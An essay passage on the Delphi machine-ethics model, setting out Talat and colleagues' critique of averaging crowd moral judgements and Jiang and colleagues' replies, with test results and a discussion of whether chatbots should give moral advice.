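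Delphi's verdicts matched those of the crowd workers 92.8 per cent of the time on examples it had not been trained on. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. It also labelled genocide okay "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how visitors to the public website soon got racist and sexist verdicts from it. The website had a disclaimer within days, and users later had to accept a set of terms.

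Most of the crowd workers whose backgrounds are known were white Americans. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticize the crowd's make-up but argue that even a perfectly representative crowd would not solve the main problem. Data on moral opinions can support a description of what people think, but a model's answer of "it's wrong" is an instruction to the user, and it treats the most common view as the correct one.

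Talat and colleagues compare averaging people's moral views to a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, and they think it is a category error to treat morality the same way. In some parts of Europe, they point out, most people hold prejudiced views of the Roma, which a model trained on a representative sample could adopt. Societies have often corrected such views because dissenters argued against them, but dissenters have little effect on an average. They call a model built this way "populism without democracy", because it relies on majority opinion without letting anyone debate the result.

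Jiang and colleagues replied in a 2022 revision of their paper that Delphi is descriptive, like the World Values Survey, which publishes people's moral views without endorsing them. They also rejected the claim that conflicting judgements can't produce a consistent moral system. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions, then adjust both the intuitions and their general principles until the two fit. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium, and this process is the best-known method for working out what people would endorse on reflection.

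The second reply is sound, but Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi did not carry out that method. It covered only the starting point, people's unexamined judgements. The comparison with the World Values Survey is weaker. The survey reports what percentage of people in a country gave each answer, whereas Delphi answered "it's wrong" without saying whose view that was. The comparison would hold if Delphi's answer had said that most American crowd workers would disapprove, but a disclaimer elsewhere on the page is not enough.

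Jiang and colleagues also suggest that, if there are objective moral truths, averaging many judgements might bring a machine closer to them, just as averaging many guesses can give a better estimate of the number of marbles in a jar. But averaging cancels only the errors that people make independently, so a prejudice that most people share remains in the average no matter how many people a researcher asks.

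The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests on the need for something besides opinion. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration by pairing 38 rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 per cent of the statements, most often those about poor and homeless people. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have been a description of how the world treats the poor. The researchers knew that using the Declaration as a standard meant overruling some people's opinions, such as support for slavery, which the Declaration forbids.

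Their later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), goes further in this direction. It describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants. The researchers also built a version that combines these predictions with ten moral principles, such as "do not kill", to find the verdict that best fits both. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on morally extreme cases that users had devised to trip the system up, but fell by 2.0 per cent on ordinary ones. They say Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions.

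Talat and colleagues' objection applies equally to the liberal skew. A belief isn't proved right by being common, whether among people who write on the web or among everyone in the world, so anyone who wants a model to follow either group needs a further argument. The best argument for a representative record is probably about fairness. People have a claim to some say over systems that affect them, just as they have a claim to a vote even if they vote unwisely. But voters can also campaign, change their minds and vote out a government, while someone whose opinion merely ends up in a training set cannot.

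Talat and colleagues would prefer to keep machines out of moral judgement altogether. A seat belt protects people without understanding ethics, and they think AI could likewise have safety features while people make the moral decisions. This may work for a car or a program that sorts job applications, but it is harder with a chatbot that people already ask for advice. If the chatbot declines to answer the woman whose parents have chosen her husband, she is left with her parents' view. If it only lists her options, someone has still decided whether to include refusing the marriage.
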